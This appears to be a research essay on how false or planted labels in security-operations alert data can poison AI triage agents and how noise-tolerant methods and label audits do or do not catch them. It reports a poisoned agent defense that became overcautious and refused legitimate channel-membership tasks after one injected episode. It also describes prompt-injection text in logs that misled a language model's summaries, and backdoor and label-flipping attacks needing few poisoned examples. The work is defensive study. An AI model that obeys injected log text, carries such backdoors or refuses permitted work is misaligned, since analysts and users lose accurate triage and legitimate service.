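A learner can still find the best rule by choosing the one that disagrees least with the labels. But the gap in disagreement between a good rule and a bad one shrinks to 1 − 2*r* times its original size. Random variation in a sample falls only with the square root of its size, so the learner needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2*r*)² times as many labels. When *r* is 17%, the rate at which analysts in the European field study closed real threats as benign, that is about 2.3 times as many. At 40%, it is 25 times as many. The calculation assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. It also assumes that every alert is equally likely to get a wrong label,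 which isn't true of honest errors in a SOC.

The malicious-error model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, gives the adversary much more power. Chance still decides which examples the adversary can corrupt, but the adversary may replace each one with any alert and any label. Kearns and Li later proved that no learner in this model can guarantee an error rate below *e* once the corrupted share reaches *e* / (1 + *e*). For an error rate of 5%, that share is about 4.8%.

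The proof is another two-world argument. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine past cases, of which 50 involve a remote-support program. Either the company authorized the program and all 50 are benign, or an intruder brought it in and all 50 are malicious. The adversary adds 50 invented cases about the program with the opposite verdict. In both worlds, the data now contain 50 cases that label the program benign and 50 that label it malicious, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. If it chooses wrongly, it will misjudge 5% of future alerts. The invented cases make up only 50 of the 1,050 cases, or 4.8%. Collecting more data does not help if the adversary keeps the same proportion.

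An insider who can only close existing alerts does not have this power, but an intruder who can both trigger alerts and use an analyst's account may come close. The limit also applies to a learner that must handle any possible mix of alerts, so a SOC whose alerts are easier to classify might tolerate more.

The limit disappears if the adversary can change only labels and the alerts are still selected at random. Diochnos presents a result by Sloan that the number of labels sufficient to learn the right rule despite random flips is also sufficient against this adversary. If the adversary doesn't flip a label, it stays correct, which helps the right rule at least as much as any bad one.

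Choosing which labels to change makes a large difference. In Diochnos's example, the learner groups similar cases and follows the majority in each group. An attacker who can change slightly more than *e*/2 of the labels can raise the learner's error rate to *e*. Changing 26 of the 50 remote-support labels, or 2.6% of the 1,000, is enough to raise it to 5%.

| Who selects the cases | What the attacker can change | Corrupted share that defeats a 5% error target |
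|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing (labels flip at random) | None below 50%, given enough labels |
| Chance | The label | None below 50%, given enough labels |
| Chance | The whole case | 4.8%, for any learner |
| The attacker | The label | Slightly over 2.5%, for a learner that follows the majority |

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversaries who can replace whole examples. When 5% of the examples are replaced, the lowest error rate that a learner with fixed decision rules can guarantee is about 5.3% if those examples are picked at random, and 10% if the adversary picks them after seeing all the data. The paper also proves that a practical method for handling randomly placed corruption can be converted into one for chosen corruption with about the same increase in error, as long as the method works for every mix of examples.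 For methods designed around one known mix, the increase can be far greater.

One method in their paper benefits when the same example appears with both labels, because the adversary must have supplied at least one of them. A SOC cannot draw that conclusion, since honest analysts often give similar alerts opposite labels.

The percentages in the table concern average accuracy, but an attacker may need only one mistake. An agent could judge 99.9% of alerts correctly and still dismiss every alert about the domain that the intruder plans to use. A SOC should therefore not treat its tolerance for honest errors as a safety margin against planted ones. But a faulty runbook that led analysts to mislabel 26 of the 50 remote-support cases would do the same damage as the attacker. The damage depends on where the errors fall, and an attack or an honest mistake can produce the same pattern.

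### The deceived analyst

Almost everything that helps to expose an imitator fails when the false label comes from a deceived analyst. In the payroll example, the intruder named a script after the new expense tool and answered the analyst's question from a hijacked mailbox. Other analysts who saw the same log and email would probably close the alert too, so repeat labels would agree. The proof by Liu and colleagues does not cover this case because the analysts' errors share a cause. The deceived analyst's session is normal, and she may do well on staged attacks that don't use the same trick.

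An attacker can deceive an AI analyst in a similar way. Logs record text that outsiders write, such as the web address they requested or the username they tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested what happens when attackers write that text to mislead a language model. They generated artificial logs, added misleading text to the malicious ones, and asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to classify each log, summarize it or recommend a response. They tested every combination of four kinds of misleading text, four levels of defense and these three tasks, giving 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs in each.

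Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify a malicious log as benign. With no defenses, false claims of authority succeeded on 68% of malicious logs. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked the fields as untrusted data, but rose to 33% when they also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. Across all tasks and kinds of text, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defenses to 11.8% with the strongest.

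Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. Text that imitated the structure of the log misled the model in 96% of undefended cases and 38% of the most constrained ones. In the undefended cases, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. It did not label the log benign, so a check for that word would have missed the problem. An analyst who trusted such a summary might close the alert under her own name, and nothing in the feedback would show why. The study involved no human analysts, so it does not measure how often this would happen.

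The exact rates probably do not carry over to current agents, because results of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted a 92% success rate for the blunt commands, which never worked. Real logs also differ from artificial ones, and the model had no tools for looking up other evidence.

### A harmful lesson from a correct label

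An agent can learn something harmful even when the label is right. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies a defense called SED that protects an AI agent by learning from attacks. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a security rule, which SED stores and applies to later tasks.

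In a simulated Slack workspace, the researchers hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly classified the episode as harmful. But the resulting rule was often too broad and treated membership changes as dangerous in themselves, even when an authorized user had requested them.

Before the attack, the agent completed 50 of 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks across ten runs. After one such episode, it completed 18 (36%). It refused at least one legitimate task in every run, but its performance on unrelated tasks did not change. The original attack stayed blocked in all 60 attempts. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks. Later harmless use raised its success rate to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

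The attack made the agent too strict, which is the opposite of wrongly closing an alert as benign. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, including forged evidence and instructions planted in its rules, and all five failed. The attack worked only on agents that obeyed the hidden instruction, and three current models they tested did not. The study is therefore good evidence that a defense can overgeneralize from a true label, but not that an attacker can train it to ignore intrusions.

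The same failure also occurred without an attacker. The judge sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful, and SED could then write an overly strict rule. The study did not measure how often this happened. Someone who later found a rule against adding people to channels could not tell from its wording whether an attack or a misjudgment had produced it.

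Two fixes reduced the damage. In the batch where the poisoned agent completed 52% of its legitimate tasks, giving the rule-writing model a harmless example to compare with the attack raised completion to 82%. Testing each new rule on invented legitimate requests, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised completion to 88%. On another model, the harmless example worked better than the test. Both fixes limit how broadly a lesson applies, so a SOC could use them without knowing whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

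Noor and Jiang mention an earlier attack, OEP, that teaches agents through experiences that are correct in their original setting but misleading elsewhere. An intruder could try this by serving harmless pages from a new domain for a month, while analysts correctly close the alerts about it as benign, and then using the domain to deliver malware. An agent that had learned the domain was safe might dismiss the attack, even though every label it learned from was true when an analyst entered it.

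### Why the evidence has to be examined

In these cases, the feedback record contains an honest person's user account, an ordinary session and a sincere explanation. Further statistical analysis of the labels cannot reveal the deception, so someone has to check whether the claims behind the verdict were true. In the payroll example, the software-deployment server could show whether IT sent that script to that laptop, and a phone call to IT could show whether anyone there had written the email. The intruder probably did not control either source.

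An agent can do some of this checking before it dismisses an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a triage system in which one component proposes a verdict and another challenges it. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and the system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. They tested triage systems on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario and found that this structure for investigation and review can substantially improve results. A challenger that reads only the same misleading log and email could still reach the same wrong conclusion. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields behind any benign verdict, which would at least let a reviewer see whether an outsider could have written them.

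Even a complete reconstruction may not reveal the intruder's purpose. An intruder who disguised a script only to escape notice that day would leave the same log, email and closure as one who also wanted the agent to learn from the mistake. To tell them apart, investigators would need evidence of what the intruder knew or planned, such as messages about the triage agent or repeated tests of how it responds to similar alerts.

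## Do methods that tolerate noisy labels also resist poisoning?

Noise-tolerant methods let a developer train a model, or combine several analysts' votes, when some labels are wrong. A method that a SOC uses to cope with tired analysts' mistakes often also stops an attacker who gives wrong answers everywhere. It is much less reliable against an attacker who answers honestly almost all the time and lies about one domain.

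### Combining analysts' votes

The simplest method is a majority vote. If three analysts each get 10% of alerts wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But every vote counts equally, so two careless analysts can outvote a careful one.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each labeler is without knowing any correct answers. It works in four steps:

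1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each alert's true label.
2. Compare each analyst's votes with these guesses to estimate the analyst's miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each alert is malicious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that an alert is malicious start at the overall ratio of malicious to harmless alerts. Each "malicious" vote multiplies the odds by (1 − *m*) / *f*, and each "benign" vote multiplies them by *m* / (1 − *f*), where *m* and *f* are the rates for the analyst who cast the vote.

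Suppose half the alerts are malicious. Analyst A misses 5% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts, while B and C each miss 40% and wrongly flag 10%. A calls an alert malicious, and B and C call it benign. A's vote multiplies the odds that the alert is malicious by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, and the other two votes each multiply them by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The odds become about 9.4 to 1, or a 90% probability, although the majority said benign.

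The method can identify A as the best of the three because A agrees with each colleague on about 74% of alerts, while B and C agree with each other on only 67%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore recommends the method over majority voting when labelers have different error patterns.

It assumes that labelers err independently once the true label is fixed, as *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) states. It also needs information beyond the votes. *BayesPath* (2026) explains, for a medical imaging system, that the votes fit equally well if the possible answers are swapped. A SOC would normally settle this by assuming that most of its analysts do better than guessing.

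### How two accounts can outvote three analysts

Now suppose three analysts each mislabel 10% of alerts, and an attacker controls two more accounts. All five label the same 200 alerts, of which 100 are malicious. The attacker's accounts label every alert correctly except 10 malicious ones about one domain, which both label benign.

On about seven of those 10 alerts, all three honest analysts say "malicious", so the majority vote is correct by three votes to two. The Dawid-Skene method starts from that vote, and after one round it gives these alerts a 74% probability of being malicious. Over the next rounds the probability falls to 53%, 29%, 9% and then below 1%. The method ends up mislabeling every alert on the domain, and more data in the same proportions would not change the outcome.

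The method accepts the two accounts' labels because they always agree. If labelers err independently, two who always agree are most likely both right nearly all the time. As the method gives their votes more weight, it starts to count the honest analysts' correct votes about the domain as false alarms. This raises the analysts' estimated false alarm rate from 10% to 17%, which lowers their influence further.

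Lying more often would have hurt the attacker. If the two accounts had lied about 30 of the 100 malicious alerts, the method would have detected their high miss rate, and its final estimate would have given the alerts that all three honest analysts flagged a 93% probability of being malicious.

*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated an online labeling pool of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two methods that estimate reliability statistically kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, although results varied more between runs as saboteurs were added. A simpler weighted vote did worse than a plain majority vote once saboteurs reached about 30%. These thresholds are weak evidence about attackers who behave well most of the time. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, by Tahmasebian and colleagues, points out that adversaries can answer some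 tasks reliably to build trust and give wrong answers on the tasks they care about.

A common way to handle unreliable labelers is to check them against items with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labeled video clips, fixes the correct answers for a trusted subset and uses them to set each labeler's starting error rates. A SOC could do the same with staged attacks. But the attacker's two accounts would label the staged attacks correctly and earn even more trust, unless one involved the domain they were protecting.

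Looking for accounts that agree too often is more promising. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) identify adversaries, who may be cooperating, using statistics on the responses of pairs of labelers. In the example, the two accounts agree on all 200 alerts, while any two honest analysts agree on about 82%. However, two honest analysts who follow the same faulty runbook would also agree more often than if their errors were independent. The check can therefore find a group whose votes deserve less weight, but it can't show why the members agree.

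### Keeping the examples a model finds easy

Selective training needs only one label per alert. While a model trains, its loss on an example measures how far its current answer is from the recorded label. Neural networks usually learn broad, consistent patterns first and memorize exceptions later. If the loss on an example stays high while the loss on similar examples falls, its label may be wrong.

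*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a training method. The developer gives two networks the same small batch of examples. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. Without this swap, each network would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. At first both networks keep almost every example. Over the first ten passes through the data, they drop a growing share, until it equals the share of wrong labels, which the developer has to know in advance or estimate.

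Co-teaching worked well on handwritten digits with artificial label noise. When Han and colleagues randomly changed half of the labels, ordinary training reached 66% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 91%. When they changed 45% of each digit's labels to one particular other digit, which is closer to a shared honest mistake, ordinary training reached 57% and Co-teaching 88%. With 20% random noise, the gain was smaller, from 94% to 97%.

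A high loss can also mean that an example is unusual. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025), a study of medical images, warns that these methods may discard correctly labeled examples that are hard to classify. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies Co-teaching to astronomical detections, adds that the filter doesn't adjust for noise concentrated in one class, so it may discard informative examples of real events. In a SOC, the unusual examples include the real threats. If one alert in a thousand is malicious and the filter drops the 10% with the highest loss, it could drop every correctly labeled threat even though 99% of the alerts it drops are harmless.

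### Why the easy examples may be the poisoned ones

An honest mistake usually contradicts the correct labels on similar examples, which makes it hard to learn. A backdoor is easier to learn because the trigger always comes with the same label and is simpler to recognize than the features that matter. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, planted nine kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by poisoning 10% of the training images. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. In six, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Co-teaching's filter would tend to keep these low-loss images and discard difficult clean ones.

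Li and colleagues' own method looks for poisoned examples among those the model learns most easily. Early in training, it pushes an example's loss back up whenever the loss falls below a threshold. Backdoor examples tend to end up below the threshold anyway because their loss falls so quickly. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to get those wrong, which weakens the link between the trigger and the planted label. Li and colleagues report that this reduced the success rates of ten attacks to near that of random guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

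Simply deleting the easy examples did not work. Some poisoned images still had a high loss. Two of the stronger attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a filter that missed a few could fail. If the developer waited longer before filtering, many clean images also had a low loss by then.

Co-teaching treats the examples that are hardest to learn as suspect, while Anti-Backdoor Learning suspects the easiest. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can influence which assumption holds. Models learned strong backdoors, those with large triggers and many poisoned examples, before they learned the clean data. An attacker can weaken a backdoor by adding "cover" examples, which contain the trigger but have the correct label. The model then fits the clean data first, so the poisoned examples no longer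 stand out as easy.

Guo and colleagues tested eight earlier defenses against three attacks. Each defense failed against at least one attack, which succeeded more than 60% of the time. Their own method combines a check for weak backdoors with a check for strong ones, and it kept the success rate below 10% for all three attacks. It needs a small set of examples with verified labels, such as ten per class.

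The same thing could happen by accident in a SOC. If every alert about an attacker's domain carries a false "benign" label, the domain name perfectly predicts that label, and a filter that keeps easy examples will probably keep the poison. If colleagues have correctly labeled other alerts about that domain as malicious, their labels act like cover examples. The false closures then look more like ordinary noise, and a method like Co-teaching is more likely to drop them.

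An attacker can defeat these filters even without a trigger. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a network on correctly labeled images and recorded which wrong labels conflicted most with what it had learned. They then assigned those wrong labels to images, usually clear examples instead of borderline ones. Because the wrong labels formed clusters, a new network learned them before the correct ones.

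All 11 noise-tolerant methods tested on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy during training when 40% of the labels were wrong.

| Training method | Labels changed at random | Labels chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 59% |
| Co-teaching | 85% | 57% |
| DivideMix | 95% | 58% |
| Robust DivideMix | 95% | 87% |

DivideMix uses the loss to separate probably clean examples from doubtful ones, then ignores the doubtful labels but still learns from the images. It performed very well against random noise, but no better than ordinary training against errors chosen by an attacker. Zhang, Song and colleagues designed Robust DivideMix to resist their own attack, so its result does not show how it would handle a different one. Their attacker also had to change a large share of the labels, and aimed to lower overall accuracy rather than hide one intrusion.

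### Modeling each labeler separately

Selective training usually ignores who gave each label. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, tested whether knowing the labeler helps when honest and deliberate mistakes are mixed. Their setting resembles a SOC in that each item had only one labeler.

The researchers used MNIST, the handwritten digits from the Co-teaching tests, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The labelers were neural networks. For MNIST, they trained ten networks on 200 images each, which gave an honest error rate of about 7.6%. For SVHN, they trained five networks on 20,000 images each, with an error rate of about 9%. An honest labeler gave its best guess for each image, while an adversary gave its second-best guess, which is usually wrong but plausible. An adversary sometimes gave the right answer by accident because its best guess could be wrong.

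In one attack, a single adversary flooded the data with labels while the honest labelers' contribution stayed fixed. In the other, the researchers increased the number of adversaries while every labeler supplied the same number of labels.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding: honest labelers | 9, with 1,000 labels each | 4, with 20,000 labels each |
| Flooding: labels from one adversary | 0 to 49,000 | 0 to 424,000 |
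| Several adversaries: labels from each labeler | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| Several adversaries: number | 0 to 9 of 10 | 0 to 4 of 5 |

Dawson and Polikar compared DivideMix with SEAL and PLC, which use a model's own predictions to correct labels. All three failed as the adversary added more false labels. In the largest attack, the adversary's false labels made up about 84% of all labels in both datasets.

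The researchers' own method resisted the flooding attack. It first trains a separate model of each labeler, using that labeler's answers and the images other people labeled, with those labels removed. Each model then predicts how its labeler would have labeled every image, and a vote-combining method merges the predictions for each image into one label. Finally, DivideMix trains a classifier on the merged labels to deal with the remaining honest errors. When the researchers left out this last step, the method still resisted the adversary but performed worse under honest noise.

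Flooding fails against this method because each labeler gets one vote, no matter how many labels they submit. An adversary with 49,000 labels still gets only one model, and so one vote in ten on MNIST. A larger group of adversaries does get more votes. The labeler-aware method withstood a larger fraction of adversaries than the other three methods did, but it also failed once there were too many.

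The adversaries in this test lied about everything, which makes them easier to outvote than an insider who lies about one domain. The approach could still help against the insider. If the models of eleven colleagues have learned from similar intrusions, they may all predict "malicious" for alerts about the domain and outvote the insider's model. If the intrusion looks like nothing the colleagues have labeled, their models have no good basis for a prediction. The colleagues' models could also outvote an honest specialist who alone understands a certain kind of alert. The test did not measure this problem because it assumed that every labeler sees the same mix of items.

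### A share of the labels or a number of labels

Developers usually describe noise tolerance as a percentage, such as training an accurate model with 20% of the labels wrong. A percentage works for honest errors because their number grows with the amount of data. A SOC with 100,000 labeled closures and a 5% error rate has 5,000 wrong labels. An attacker who plants 50 more raises the rate by only 0.05 percentage points. But the honest errors may be spread over thousands of indicators, with correct labels on similar alerts to counteract them, while all 50 planted labels push the model toward the same conclusion about the same domain.

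Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether clean data dilutes an attack. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, so that the model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked on every model with 250. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

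This main result concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. A SOC's labels would enter later, during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Souly and colleagues also tested that stage, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

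The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on what the model is meant to learn from them. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples that pair a trigger with the single word "Sure" and make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an AI agent and used 161 training runs to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data.

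| Study | Planted behavior | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | About 50 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool calls | None worked below 750, and success was common from about 1,000 |

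In SilentCall, attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed at every dilution tested, and the threshold was 750 even where they made up 49% of the data. The number needed can also depend on training settings. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 20 to 90 for 80% success, depending on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), average success rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24, but with 22, only some random selections of examples worked. Accuracy on clean examples stayed near 95%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

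A small number of poisoned examples does not always succeed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), when 0.01% or less of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. Training on clean data after the poison can also remove a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, this eventually reduced the attack's success to almost zero, although the decline was slow in pretraining.

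Adding clean data to poisoned data can also help a model learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a model failed to learn a backdoor from a small poisoned set, but learned it reliably when the researchers added clean examples of the same task. The model learned from the clean examples which feature explained the odd answers. In a SOC, a model trained only on false closures about one domain might learn to call everything benign. If it also sees similar alerts about other domains labeled "malicious", the domain name becomes the best explanation for the difference in labels.

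None of these experiments used analysts' verdicts on alerts, so a SOC should not treat 50 or 250 as a safe limit. But they do show that a low percentage of suspicious labels does not rule out a successful attack. Attacks that change only labels can also be efficient. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made an attack succeed 99.7% of the time.

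### An experiment with alert triage

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) studied a setting closer to a SOC in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. In their scenario, a security team adopts a fine-tuned model that an attacker has trained to dismiss alerts about one user, "Alice".

They wrote 1,000 simple artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user name, a sentence about a suspicious process and a label. They then wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice, labeled them all benign, added 100 to the training data and kept the other 100 for testing. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with and without the false labels.

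| Model | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean labels | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean labels | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the false labels created a reliable backdoor. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoned models called every alert benign. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 17.3% and never dismissed one of Alice's alerts. A model that called every alert malicious would get the same results if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. On that test set, a model that called every alert benign would score 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored. Ruling this out would require knowing how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned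 models caught, which the researchers do not report.

Either way, 100 false labels did great damage. But if the models stopped detecting threats altogether, the attack was not a hidden backdoor, and a SOC could discover it by testing the models on a handful of known attacks. Overall accuracy would be a poor warning, since the poisoned Qwen scored only about three points lower than the clean one.

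The clean Qwen model dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, even though it was trained without any poisoned labels. An investigator who found that rate in a deployed model might suspect an attack when the model had only learned the task badly. The fair comparison is with the dismissal rate of a model trained the same way on labels known to be clean, and with the deployed model's dismissal rate for other users' malicious alerts.

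### Applying these methods in a SOC

Most alerts get one label, so a SOC that wants to combine votes has to collect more labels. A SOC as busy as the supercomputing center in Illinois could not label every alert three times, but it could focus the extra labeling on rules that seldom fire, where a single closure has the most influence on an agent. If 100 such rules each produce four closures a month, getting two extra labels for every closure would require 800 more labels a month. The extra labels should be independent, and at least one of the additional analysts should check evidence outside the alert in case an intruder deceived the first analyst.

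Using AI models as extra voters would be cheaper, but similar models are likely to make similar mistakes. Three models misled by the same log entry would resemble the attacker's two accounts in the earlier example. The Dawid-Skene method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, and their votes might outweigh those of the analysts who were right. A SOC can reduce this risk by counting closely related models as one voter.

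Labeler-aware training requires a record of who gave each label, but it does not require repeat labels. SOC case systems already keep this record, and a developer who removes the names before training loses the information that protected Dawson and Polikar's method from flooding. The names are less useful if analysts share an account or if an automated playbook closes cases under a person's name. Real threats are also rare, so one analyst's history may contain too few to show how that analyst judges them.

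Selective training has no direct equivalent for an agent that looks up past cases, because the underlying model does not train on them. There is no early training stage in which false closures could stand out as easy or hard to learn. The agent may also follow only the closest precedent, in which case it does not average across cases.

A developer can add some averaging to the lookup. The agent could report the benign share for each analyst separately and count a batch of closures by one analyst as a single precedent. It could also dismiss an alert based on past cases only if at least two analysts had independently closed similar ones. An attacker with one stolen account would then need a second account or an honest colleague's mistake. On a rule with four closures a month, the agent would often find only one analyst's cases and have to investigate without relying on precedent.

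## Can a label audit find the poison?

Noise-tolerant training leaves wrong labels in the data but is designed to limit their effect. A label audit scores every existing label by how suspicious it looks, so that a SOC can delete, correct or re-review the worst ones. In experiments on images, some audits found most of the labels an attacker had planted, but only when they compared the images using a model that had not been trained on those labels. They also flagged many correct labels.

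### Comparing each alert with its neighbors

A nearest-neighbor audit assumes that similar alerts should have the same label. Software represents each alert as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar alerts get similar numbers. For each alert, it then finds the *k* alerts with the closest vectors and counts how many carry a different label:

suspicion score = (nearest alerts with a different label) / *k*

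Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose a SOC sets *k* to 3 and scores each of ten alerts from 0 to 10 on how rare its script is in the company and how suspicious its web domain looks.

| Alert | Script, domain | Label | Labels of the three nearest alerts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8 | Malicious | 2 malicious, 1 benign | 0.33 |
| 2 | 8, 9 | Malicious | 2 malicious, 1 benign | 0.33 |
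| 3 | 9, 8 | Malicious | 2 malicious, 1 benign | 0.33 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | Benign | 3 malicious | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | Benign | 3 benign | 0 |
| 6 | 1, 2 | Benign | 3 benign | 0 |
| 7 | 2, 1 | Benign | 3 benign | 0 |
| 8 | 2, 2 | Benign | 3 benign | 0 |
| 9 | 3, 2 | Benign | 2 benign, 1 malicious | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3, 3 | Malicious | 3 benign | 1 |

Alerts 4 and 10 both get the highest possible score. Alert 4 looks like it was wrongly closed as benign, because its three nearest neighbors are all malicious. Alert 10 has the only malicious label in a group of routine alerts. It could be a false alarm, or an intrusion that one analyst recognized even though it resembled ordinary IT work.

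Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used this idea against an attacker who changes labels but not the items. They trained simple classifiers on 100 examples at a time from each of three collections: breast-cancer measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam and legitimate emails. Their simulated attacker tried every flip, kept the one that did the most harm, and repeated this until 20% of the labels were wrong. The average error rate rose to 2.8 times its original level on the cancer data, 6 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the emails.

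Paudice and colleagues expected a damaging attacker to flip labels deep inside a class, where the new label would differ from those of all the neighbors. Their defense gave each example the most common label among its neighbors. This brought the error rate back to about its original level on the cancer data and the emails, and slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, the defense made the classifiers slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

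They left two harder cases to future work: attackers who try to avoid detection, and false labels that support each other. An attacker who wants an agent to ignore one domain could easily do both.

### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

*Confident Learning*, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in a paper of that name, looks for labels that a model's predictions contradict. It works in three steps:

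1. Split the cases into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, take all the cases that carry it and average the probability the model gave to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag a case if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels reach their thresholds, use the most probable one.

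Suppose the threshold is 0.95 for "benign" and only 0.3 for "malicious", because the model has seen few attacks and rarely assigns them a high probability. An analyst closed an alert as benign, and the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.65 and "malicious" 0.35. Only "malicious" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the closure even though "benign" has the higher probability. Separate thresholds help keep a very common label from hiding errors in a rare one.

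Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds exactly the labels that are wrong. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label, not on the item itself. Honest analysts violate this condition when they mislabel hard alerts more often than easy ones, and so does an attacker who mislabels a single domain. Checking each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts does not solve the problem. If an attacker plants 12 false closures about a domain, the model that checks any one part has trained on about nine of them and may have learned that the domain is harmless.

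Even without an attacker, errors that all run in the same direction can mislead the method. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, to a similar category. Only 56% of the labels that Confident Learning flagged were wrong, which is not much better than picking labels at random. When run on the original, correct labels, it still flagged 4.6% of them.

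Some flags point to a problem with the categories. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labeled "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. A SOC whose analysts use "benign" and "false positive" interchangeably would probably get many flags of this kind.

### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add a trigger to some training images and give them the label the attacker wants. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that changing only the labels can be enough. Their attack, FLIP, works for an attacker who controls some of the people labeling a dataset but cannot change the images.

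The attacker first trains their own models on images that contain the trigger and records how the models' parameters change. Next, the attacker searches for labels that would change a model's parameters in the same direction when it trains on the untouched images. Finally, the attacker makes the label changes that the search ranked highest. The victim then trains on ordinary images with some wrong labels and ends up with a model that responds to a trigger absent from its training data. With 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 changed, the trigger worked 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

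Dey and Islam used FLIP to test label audits, changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels (3%) each time. In one version, adding a faint wave pattern to pictures of trucks made the model classify them as deer 99.7% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell from about 92.6% to 89.5%.

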